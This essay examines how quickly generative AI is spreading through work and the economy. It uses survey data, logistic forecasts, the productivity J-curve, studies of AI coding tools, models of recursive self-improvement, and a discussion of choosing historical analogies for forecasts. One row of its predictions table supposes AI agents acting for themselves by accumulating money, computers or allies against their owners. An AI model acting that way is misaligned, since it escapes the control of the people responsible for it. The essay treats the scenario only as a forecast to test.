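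Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured depth of use by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI. But in under 3% of tasks do more than half of the people who do the task use AI for it, according to the same economists' summary for Equitable Growth (2026), which has the same title. The highest figure is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

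In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers in autumn 2025, reported by KSL, nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and 12% used it every day.

Occupations are also adopting AI in a different order than they adopted computers. Secretaries and administrative staff were among the first to use computers, which is why a higher share of women than men used them in 1984 (30% against 22%). In 2024, 29% of men used AI, compared with 24% of women. Only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although researchers predicted 61% based on the content of their jobs.

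People's use of AI may deepen with time. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Bick and colleagues think that people learn on one task and then try others, but the keenest people may instead have started first.

### When did each technology start?

Bick and colleagues date each technology from its first mass-market product. For the computer, this is the IBM PC of August 1981, the first to sell more than a million units. For the internet, they use April 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic, and for generative AI, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They say they chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977.

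Other dates are just as easy to defend. Hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a kit computer, from 1975. The networks that became the internet adopted common protocols in 1983. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design underlying GPT-3 and ChatGPT, in 2017, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, in 2020.

| Level of use | Starting point | Years taken |
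|---|---|---|
| Computers: 25% of workers, 1984 | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 |
| | Altair 8800, 1975 | nearly 10 |
| Internet: 60% of Americans, 2002 | Opening to commerce, 1995 | 7 |
| | Common protocols, 1983 | 19 |
| Generative AI: 62% of adults under 65, 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 |
| | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 |
| | Transformer, 2017 | 9 |

The choice of start dates can make AI look slower than earlier technologies, but only if we apply a different rule to each technology. AI spread faster than the internet if both start with the event that brought in the general public, taking 3.5 years against seven. It was also faster if both start with the underlying technique, taking nine years against 19. But if AI starts in 2017 and the internet in 1995, the internet was faster, at seven years against nine. The start date matters in the same way for computers at work. A third of workers were using AI seven years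 after the transformer. Computers reached a quarter of workers nearly ten years after the Altair, which was three years after the IBM PC.

Counting every technology from its first mass-market product is consistent, but it can still mislead. We call a product mass-market only because many people bought or used it, so this method leaves out the products that failed and almost guarantees a fast start. OpenAI had sold access to similar models for over two years before ChatGPT, and few people outside the industry had noticed. Makrehchi, who calls AI's speed of adoption unprecedented, dates the personal computer from the late 1970s, which makes the computer look slower and AI's lead larger.

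A wider definition of AI changes how many people count as users, as well as the date. If AI includes the older machine learning that Parmy Olson counts, most internet users already relied on it in the 2010s through spam filters and product recommendations, though very few had decided to adopt it.

### Networks and devices already paid for

A household that wanted the internet in 1995 usually had to buy a computer and a modem and then pay for a connection. Most of ChatGPT's first users already had what they needed to use it. In 1984, only about 8% of households owned a computer, but by 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Some people didn't have to visit a new website either, because generative AI was built into software such as Microsoft's office programs. In late 2024, 14% of adults used it this way.

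This explains much of the early burst. Computers and the internet took decades to reach homes and offices, and people could then use AI on them immediately. In effect, the comparison is between building and buying those earlier systems and opening a web page on one of them.

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI also finds that technologies have spread more quickly over time. If so, we should expect any successful new technology to spread faster than the computer of 1984, and the fact that AI did is weak evidence that it is exceptional. Instagram is a better comparison because it was also a free service for people who already had the necessary device, and ChatGPT still grew much faster.

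But a service can spread quickly through an existing network without having much effect on the economy. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, had 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in July 2023, because people could join with their Instagram accounts. Few economists would expect it to have measurably raised productivity.

AI has spread quickly worldwide, but it has relied on earlier networks. OpenAI reported about 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in its "DevDay 2026 Recap". That is about one person in seven, a share that the internet took roughly a decade from 1995 to reach. But about 6 billion people were already online, so about four-fifths of internet users were not using ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT's growth has also slowed, from a gain of 500 million weekly users in the ten months to October 2025 to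 a gain of 400 million in roughly the following year, though some people may have moved to rival chatbots.

### Firms, and a ceiling that nobody can see

Firms report much less use than individuals do. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Earlier figures, such as 5.4% in February 2024, come from a narrower question and aren't directly comparable.

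Workers often start using a new technology before their employers adopt it. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, who saw this happen in the early 2010s. Employees who disliked their company's software opened Box accounts in a web browser, and the IT department often wasn't involved for the first year or two.

Counting firms also gives a shop with three staff the same weight as Walmart. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares the 18% of firms using AI with an estimate of 78%, which weights firms by their number of workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of U.S. firms but employ only 26.6% of workers. If every larger firm used AI, they would make up five of the 18 percentage points and employ 73.4% of workers. The small firms in the remaining 13 points would employ perhaps another 4% of workers, for a total of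 about 77%. The two figures are therefore compatible only if practically every firm with 50 or more employees uses AI somewhere. A trial in one department would be enough for a firm to count. Only 45% of workers say they use AI for their own jobs, and it helps with about 6% of work hours.

The two Census points look like the start of an S-curve, but extending them with the logistic equation requires assuming a ceiling K for F, the share of firms using AI. The equation implies that ln(F/(K − F)) rises by r every year, so the two points determine r once K is chosen.

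If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 100%, and the expression rises from ln(18/82) = −1.52 in November 2025 to ln(22/78) = −1.27 eight months later. That rise of 0.25 in two-thirds of a year gives an r of about 0.38. If only 40% of firms will ever have a use for AI, the expression rises from ln(18/22) = −0.20 to ln(22/18) = 0.20 over the same period, and r is about 0.60.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
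|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18% | 18% |
| July 2026 | 22% | 22% |
| July 2027 | 29% | 28% |
| July 2028 | 37% | 32% |
| End of 2029 | about 50% | 36% |

Both curves fit the data exactly, and so would a curve with any other ceiling above 22%. With a ceiling of 40%, growth was fastest in March 2026 and is already slowing, but with a ceiling of 100%, it keeps speeding up until about the end of 2029.

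Another year of data would hardly help tell the curves apart, because they differ by only about 1.5 percentage points in July 2027. Rounding in the Census figures matters more. The true shares could have been 18.5% and 21.5%, which with the 100% ceiling leads to about 42% at the end of 2029, or 17.5% and 22.5%, which leads to about 60%.

A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling on adoption from evidence other than the adoption curve, such as a study of the work done at firms that don't use AI. A plumber who works alone may have little use for AI, which would suggest a low ceiling. But the ceiling for tractors rose, and better AI systems could raise the ceiling for AI too.

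### Early arrival and unequal use

American data cover a single rich country, and most technologies have reached the rest of the world much later. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to computers and the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships, about 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet.

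Comin and Hobijn had no record of the day on which each technology arrived in each country, so they inferred it from the shape of later growth. Leaving out the terms for a country's income, their method comes down to

log(use) = a + bt + c log(t − T)

Here t is the year, T is the year the technology arrived, and b and c describe the common shape of the curve. The last term rises steeply just after T and then flattens out, so a country whose use is still climbing steeply must have started recently. The constant a is the height of the curve, which reflects how much a country uses the technology once it has it. If two countries start in the same year but a is lower by log 3 in one, that country will have a third of the other's use in every later year.

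The fall in adoption lags fits Epoch AI's claim that technologies now spread faster. Part of the fall could be an artifact of the data ending in 2003. Comin and Hobijn date the internet from 1983, so they could not have observed a lag of more than 20 years for it. This probably matters little for the internet, which had reached nearly every country by 2003.

For AI the lag has almost disappeared. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release. OpenAI did not offer it in China, but the Chinese company Baidu presented its own chatbot within four months.

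Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them (the height of the curve). In their model, the two changes together account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. How soon a country gets a technology is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from it.

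Early figures for AI look much like this. In 2025, ChatGPT's users made up about 24% of internet users in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries, so a person in a high-income country was more than a hundred times as likely to use ChatGPT. Here AI's dependence on existing networks slows its spread, because it can't reach people who are offline.

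Income explains only part of the pattern. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Eurostat found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI in 2025. The share was 48% in Denmark and 18% in Romania.

Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the United States is half of what Bick and colleagues found in November 2025. Microsoft bases its estimate on data its software collects, while the economists ask people directly. The choice of method can therefore change an estimate by as much as the gap between Denmark and Romania, so rankings that mix sources are unreliable. Rutgers University avoids one part of the problem by asking working-age adults in India the same questions used in the United States.

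Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, combined surveys of workers and firms and found that the United States was well ahead of Europe in AI use. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important share of the gap. Use also depends closely on how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage staff to use AI. European workers can open the same chatbots as Americans on the same day, so later access can't explain why they use them less.

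## Do the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies still hold?

Easy access to AI evidently doesn't remove other obstacles to its spread. Earlier technologies faced at least five. Each is a possible cause of delay, and we can check whether it applies to AI.

| Obstacle | Earlier example | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Factory owners had to buy motors and wiring | Do firms limit their use because of the price? |
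| Waiting for a better version | Farmers kept horses until tractors improved | Do buyers lose anything by starting now? |
| Skills | Manufacturers first saw electricity as just a new way to bring in power | Does the gain grow with practice? |
| Complementary changes | Electric motors paid off after a change of layout | Do gains at one step reach output and profit? |
| Rules and liability | British railways needed acts of Parliament | Does a person have to approve the result? |

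Most of the detailed evidence comes from software development. Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record each step of the work, so economists can follow a change from the first lines of code to the finished product. AI is further ahead in programming than in most other work, so an obstacle that still slows programmers probably slows other people too, but one that programmers have overcome may remain elsewhere.

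### Cost and waiting

A firm can try AI for the price of a few subscriptions, but the larger cost comes later, as use grows. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that one respondent in five worked for an organisation that had limited its use of AI because of running costs. Firms that reported the largest gains were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision.

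*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recorded such costs at a mid-sized software company. The company's monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In April, that came to about $19 for each change a developer submitted, up from less than $2. The monthly spending is still far less than an engineer's salary, so cost seems to restrain heavy users more than it deters new ones.

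Renting AI also removes much of the reason to wait for a better version. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1925 was stuck with it, but a subscriber can switch to a new model the day it comes out. Waiting still makes sense for a firm that would have to redesign its work around today's models and then again for better ones.

Price also affects which model firms choose. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published July billing data from companies that use the payment firm Ramp. These companies spent 28% of their Anthropic budget on the model Opus 4.8 and only 8% on Fable 5, and Willison thinks Fable's price put buyers off.

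### How long learning takes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

Output hardly changed when the order came. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and then kept rising. After three months with AI, developers submitted about 1.5 times as many requests as before, and after nine months, twice as many. The company didn't reach its target until the tenth month. If practice explains the rise, the necessary skills take months to learn rather than decades.

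Practice may not be the whole explanation. Developers who produce more code also use AI more, so some of what looks like learning may be higher output leading to more AI use. The models also improved during those months. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models by marking their release dates, but a made-up date in August 2025, when no model came out, appeared to have just as large an effect.

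The size of the gain is also uncertain. Output per active developer was 2.09 times as high in April 2026 as in early 2025. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which excludes changes that affected the whole company. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. However, developers chose when to start, and few companies are so favourable to AI, so gains at other firms are probably smaller.

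### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

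Developers who used all three generations of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and produced 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair because only the first figure includes the newest tools. These tools work on their own and cannot release software, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, written for MIT's business school. Without those tools, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

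Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a formula for inputs that need each other. For a single stage of production, and with equal weights, it is

Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

X is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human work that follows, and Y is output. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is only 0.25. If X rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. If X becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. On these figures, even perfect coding tools would raise output only slightly more until something speeds up or replaces the human work.

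More apps don't necessarily mean more use of apps either. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had released more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and counting releases would not show whether each one contains more than before.

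The McKinsey survey found a similar gap between workers and firms. Of its respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. The profit figure was about the same a year earlier, although the share of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion that were "scaling" AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%.

These figures are weaker evidence than measurements of output because they record what people believed about their employers, not audited accounts. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. The 37% would also stay the same if AI's contribution at a typical firm grew from 1% of profit to 4%. However, the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant didn't grow either, staying at about 6%.

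Nearly three-quarters of the successful 6% in McKinsey's survey said their firms had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group had only 92 people, and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need it.

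He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Power companies likewise found it easier to win over manufacturers who were building new plants. The gap between newer and older code is harder to attribute to good management, because it appeared within one company. But the newer code also used more modern programming languages, so its age may not be the real cause.

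### The productivity J-curve

A technology may be succeeding even when gains in profit are small. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that official figures first understate the benefits of a general-purpose technology and later overstate them.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and assigns ten of them to redesigning its work for three years. It sells 10% less, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new methods they are developing. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods let everyone produce 20% more than at the start. Measured output per worker jumps from 90% of its starting level to 120%. On a graph, the dip and the rise look roughly like a J. Part of this apparently sudden improvement is the return on three years of work whose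 results the statisticians did not count.

In simplified form, the error in measured productivity growth is

error ≈ s_U g_U − s_I g_I

Here s_I is uncounted investment as a share of output, and g_I is its growth rate. s_U is the share of income earned by the resulting know-how, and g_U is the growth rate of that know-how. At first, investment grows quickly while the know-how earns little, so the error is negative. When investment levels off, g_I falls to zero and the error becomes positive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after correcting for uncounted investment related to computers and software.

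For AI, the theory predicts weak measured gains while firms redesign work and train staff, then a period of fast growth. Profits should follow a similar path, because firms usually record training and redesign as immediate expenses. McKinsey's flat 37% fits this prediction, but it would fit equally well if AI were of little use to most firms. The theory also doesn't predict when the upturn would come. A better test would be whether profits rise sooner at firms that redesigned their work early than at their competitors.

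### Who has to approve the work?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced so many pull requests that the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by using AI for reviews too. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on far fewer pull requests.

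This removed much of the obstacle within a year, apparently without much harm, since developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. But counting reversals would miss security faults nobody has found, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company is probably not unusual in relaxing human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of more than 33,000 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects, though someone may have checked them without leaving a comment.

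A software company can usually decide how much checking it wants. Hospitals and courts often can't, and doctors worry about their liability if they rely on a chatbot. Some open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have also chosen to keep people involved. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they have introduced policies that generally allow AI but require contributors to disclose its use and a person to answer for the result. Such requirements will remain as models improve unless the people who set them change their minds.

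### A year's work in 11 days

Some of the strongest evidence that old obstacles are weakening comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Rewriting a large program is a little like replacing the shafts in a working factory. Sumner estimates that rewriting the 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a year, with no time for other improvements, but he did it in 11 days with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

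He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig into Rust, then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Early on they interfered with each other's work, so he changed their instructions. At least two more copies checked each piece of code, looking only for faults. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the code worked at that point, and Claude spent another 12 hours or so fixing about 1,600 errors before it could start making the program pass its tests.

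Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the public could not yet buy. But in July Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had been supplying the Rust version to Claude Code users since 17 June. The work had begun more than six weeks earlier, on 4 May, and even in this case testing and release took longer than writing the code.

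The port shows that old software need not lock a company in as firmly as it once did. But Sumner had two unusual advantages. He could make the important decisions himself, and Bun already had about a million automatic checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig, so Claude could quickly test whether the new program behaved like the old one. A hospital has no comparable set of checks for a new way of admitting patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that productivity gains from AI are largest in structured work whose results are easy to monitor.

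### Can AI do the reorganising?

AI could speed up its own adoption if it took over the complementary changes as well as the original task. It has begun to do this in software by reviewing code and replacing old programs. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. These organisations no longer have to wait for a supplier to make that software.

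According to Eastwood, Demirer thinks AI can ease other delays too, for example by summarising meetings or handling some of the paperwork for approvals. Demirer makes an exception for processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of that knowledge, such as which customer will accept a late delivery, is in people's heads, so someone would have to write it down before AI could use it.

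Reorganisation also involves deciding who loses a job, who gains authority and who takes the blame for a mistake. An AI system might draw up a new plan for a department in an afternoon, but the managers and staff would still have to accept it. Managers seem to expect faster change than they achieve. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% said it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the following year.

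### AI research inside the laboratories

The AI Futures Project would say that ordinary firms matter much less than the AI laboratories, because AI that speeds up AI research could soon overcome obstacles elsewhere. Anthropic has published the most about AI's role in AI research, but the figures are its own. The Next Web reported one figure in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder reported a higher one in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based those percentages on ratings by its own models.

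Having AI write most of the code has not made research proportionally faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or computers. In their model, more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if

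a × b × c > 1

- a is how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort.
- b is how much research effort rises in response to more capable AI.
- c is how much more capable AI becomes in response to better algorithms.

Algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set a at 1. They use an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI to put c at about 6.5. That means b must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

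Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the current gain is 9% a point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, and on the index's 16-point rise since early 2025. But they think the engineers very likely exaggerated. If research became only twice as fast over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% a point. To meet the threshold throughout the period, AI would have had to make research about 11 times as productive.

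The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With the other numbers unchanged, this would raise a to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The engineers' 9% would then be enough, but 4% would not. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this is making total research effort grow faster than threefold, a is lower and the threshold is higher.

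Fast progress on benchmarks can't show whether AI's improvement is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which finds a similar threshold using a different model, concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it. A laboratory that hires more researchers and buys more chips can progress quickly even if AI adds little to its research.

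An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve.

### Would the rest of the economy still matter?

The fast spread of AI inside a few laboratories would matter a great deal if it produced AI that was better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think faster progress in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. AI might improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Laboratories could then make rapid progress while hospitals and law firms changed little.

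Laboratories also depend on everyone else for money, electricity and land. If customers adopt AI slowly, laboratories' revenue grows more slowly and they can buy fewer chips, unless investors make up the difference. Local opposition can also stop construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

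These limits would matter less if better algorithms let laboratories do more with the chips they have. Some obstacles outside the laboratories would shrink too, because people would need to check a more reliable system less often. But a new drug would still need trials in patients, and a court would still have to hear both sides. If laboratories progressed rapidly, today's pace of adoption would therefore be a poor guide to the future, but adoption still wouldn't be immediate.

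### Predictions for the next two years

People who expect slow change and people who expect fast change make fairly similar predictions about ordinary workplaces until early 2029, so their main disagreement before then is about AI research. The table extends each position to the end of 2028. Some entries come directly from these people, and others follow from their arguments.

| Position | Expected by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
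|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, as with electricity | More use, but modest gains where firms have not reorganised | Large productivity gains in many industries without much reorganisation |
| A familiar wave, as with the internet | Use keeps growing even if investment falls and some AI companies fail | Use falls along with investment and does not recover |
| AI breaks the pattern | AI does much more of AI research, and progress speeds up | AI does most of the research, but progress does not speed up |
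| AI systems act for themselves | Some agents gain money, computers or allies and use them to gain more | Owners quickly regain control after each incident |

The J-curve is most consistent with AI spreading slowly, but it allows for a rapid rise in productivity once firms have finished reorganising. Executives do not expect such a rise soon. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

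Forecasts about AI research vary far more. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a 2025 study by METR, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Clark's forecast and the study's could both be right, because AI could do all the research without growth tripling if each improvement were harder to make than the last.

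Laboratories already have much of the information needed to judge these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also suggest randomised trials that measure how much faster researchers work with a more capable model.

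## How to choose and test a historical case

AI labs have not yet published most of the figures that would show how fast AI research is speeding up, so forecasters still rely heavily on past cases. Their choice of cases can decide the forecast before they look at any evidence about AI. Someone who starts from steam power will expect AI to spread much more slowly than someone who starts from the smartphone.

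### Which cases are similar enough?

In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn noticed that anything we want to predict belongs to an indefinite number of classes. A man of 50 who applies for life insurance may also be a smoker, a farmer and a keen swimmer, and these groups die at different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It most obviously affects people who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it affect the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. A theory of belief can avoid the problem only by leaving open which comparisons should shape our beliefs, and it then gives us little guidance.

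Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The man may have one definite chance of dying this year given that he smokes, and another given that he swims. For AI, this would mean saying, "If AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, it will probably take decades." That makes the assumption explicit, but a firm deciding whether to retrain its staff still has to choose which condition to act on.

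AI fits several reference classes that suggest very different speeds. Steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, while free online services have reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years. Part of this difference arises because the first comparison measures productivity and the second counts users, so a forecaster has to decide what to predict before choosing a class.

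A narrower class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. If the class includes only general-purpose technologies that people can use on devices they already own and instruct in ordinary language, AI may be the only member.

### Few cases, and related ones

Suppose we accept steam, electricity and computers as the right class and use their delays of roughly 100, 40 and 24 years to predict AI's. The usual range for a new case is

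x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of cases, x̄ is the average of their values and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the values spread around the average. The multiplier t depends on n and is 4.3 for a 95% range from three cases. Delays can't be negative, so it makes sense to calculate with their logarithms and convert the result back into years. This gives a middle estimate of 46 years and a range from just over one year to nearly 1,700.

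Three cases are more useful for a rougher question, such as whether the next delay will be longer than 20 years, as all three were. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened in all of n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 80% for three cases. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent draws from the same population, which is seldom true of technologies.

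Anthropologists know this difficulty as Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. If two neighbouring peoples share a custom because one copied the other, they provide little more evidence than one people would. When every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about the average is

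n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Comin and Hobijn's study of adoption lags covered 15 technologies. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.5, all 15 would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Nobody knows the real correlation between cases, but it is unlikely to be zero. Computers needed electricity, and the web needed computers and telephone lines. The shorter delays for later technologies may show only that each one could use what earlier ones had put in place. People also learn from earlier cases. A manager who knows how long factory owners kept their line shafts may reorganise sooner. If many managers did this, electricity would become a worse guide to how fast AI spreads.

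### Survivors and hindsight

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) begins with a scene from Werner Herzog's film *Aguirre, the Wrath of God*. Spanish conquistadors are searching for El Dorado, and their leader wants to turn back. His assistant, Aguirre, says that Cortés disobeyed an order to return and won riches and glory in Mexico. The men go on, but El Dorado does not exist. Aguirre could cite Cortés because Cortés had succeeded, and his argument left out everyone who had disobeyed orders and died in the forest.

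Comparisons between technologies often leave out the ones that failed. In 1970 the American telephone company AT&T launched a video telephone service, the Picturephone, and its executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. It never reached 500 customers. Hardly anyone compares AI to the Picturephone, partly because it failed. The term "general-purpose technology" adds to the problem, because economists can apply it with confidence only after a technology has spread through most of the economy. Anyone who compares AI only to steam, electricity and the internet is assuming that it will spread as widely as they did, and is asking only how long that will take.

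Even people who include the failures already know how each case ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. He told different readers different outcomes and asked how likely each outcome had been. People rated the outcome they had been told about as more likely than other readers did, even when they tried to ignore it.

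Hindsight also affects where historians mark the beginning and end of an episode. The choice of start date can reverse a comparison between AI and the internet, and end dates are no easier to identify at the time. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, but economists needed several more years of data to be confident that this was more than an ordinary upswing. If AI clearly raises productivity in 2031, historians may describe 2026 as a year in which firms were busy reorganising, but if the gain never comes, they may look at the same modest figures for 2026 and describe it as the height of a bubble.

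### Choosing a case to fit the conclusion

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration supported rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. According to Khong, officials called their critics appeasers, and some said the right comparison was Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938. Opponents said the policy would lead to another Vietnam. Each side chose the case that supported what it already wanted to do. Jeffrey Record studied how heavily American foreign policy has relied on these two comparisons since the Second World War.

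In the debate about AI, someone who expects a crash can choose the railways of the 1840s, and someone who expects rapid change can choose the wartime conversion of car factories. Both examples are real, but the value of each as evidence depends on how the person found it, which readers usually can't tell.

Forecasters can avoid picking only the cases that suit their argument by writing down a selection rule before looking up how the cases turned out. The rule might be to include every technology that a major newspaper called revolutionary between 1950 and 2000. That list would include the Picturephone if a major newspaper had called it revolutionary, even if it weakened the forecaster's argument. Forecasters can also ask whether they would still use a case if it had ended the other way. Someone who cites electricity to argue that AI will spread slowly, but would have dismissed it as irrelevant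 if factories had changed in five years, isn't basing their forecast on electricity.

### What analogies did in the Vietnam decisions

On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, answered that staying out created a greater risk of a third world war, and asked whether the others couldn't see the similarity to their "own indolence at Munich". He was arguing that indolence had led to a world war once and would do so again.

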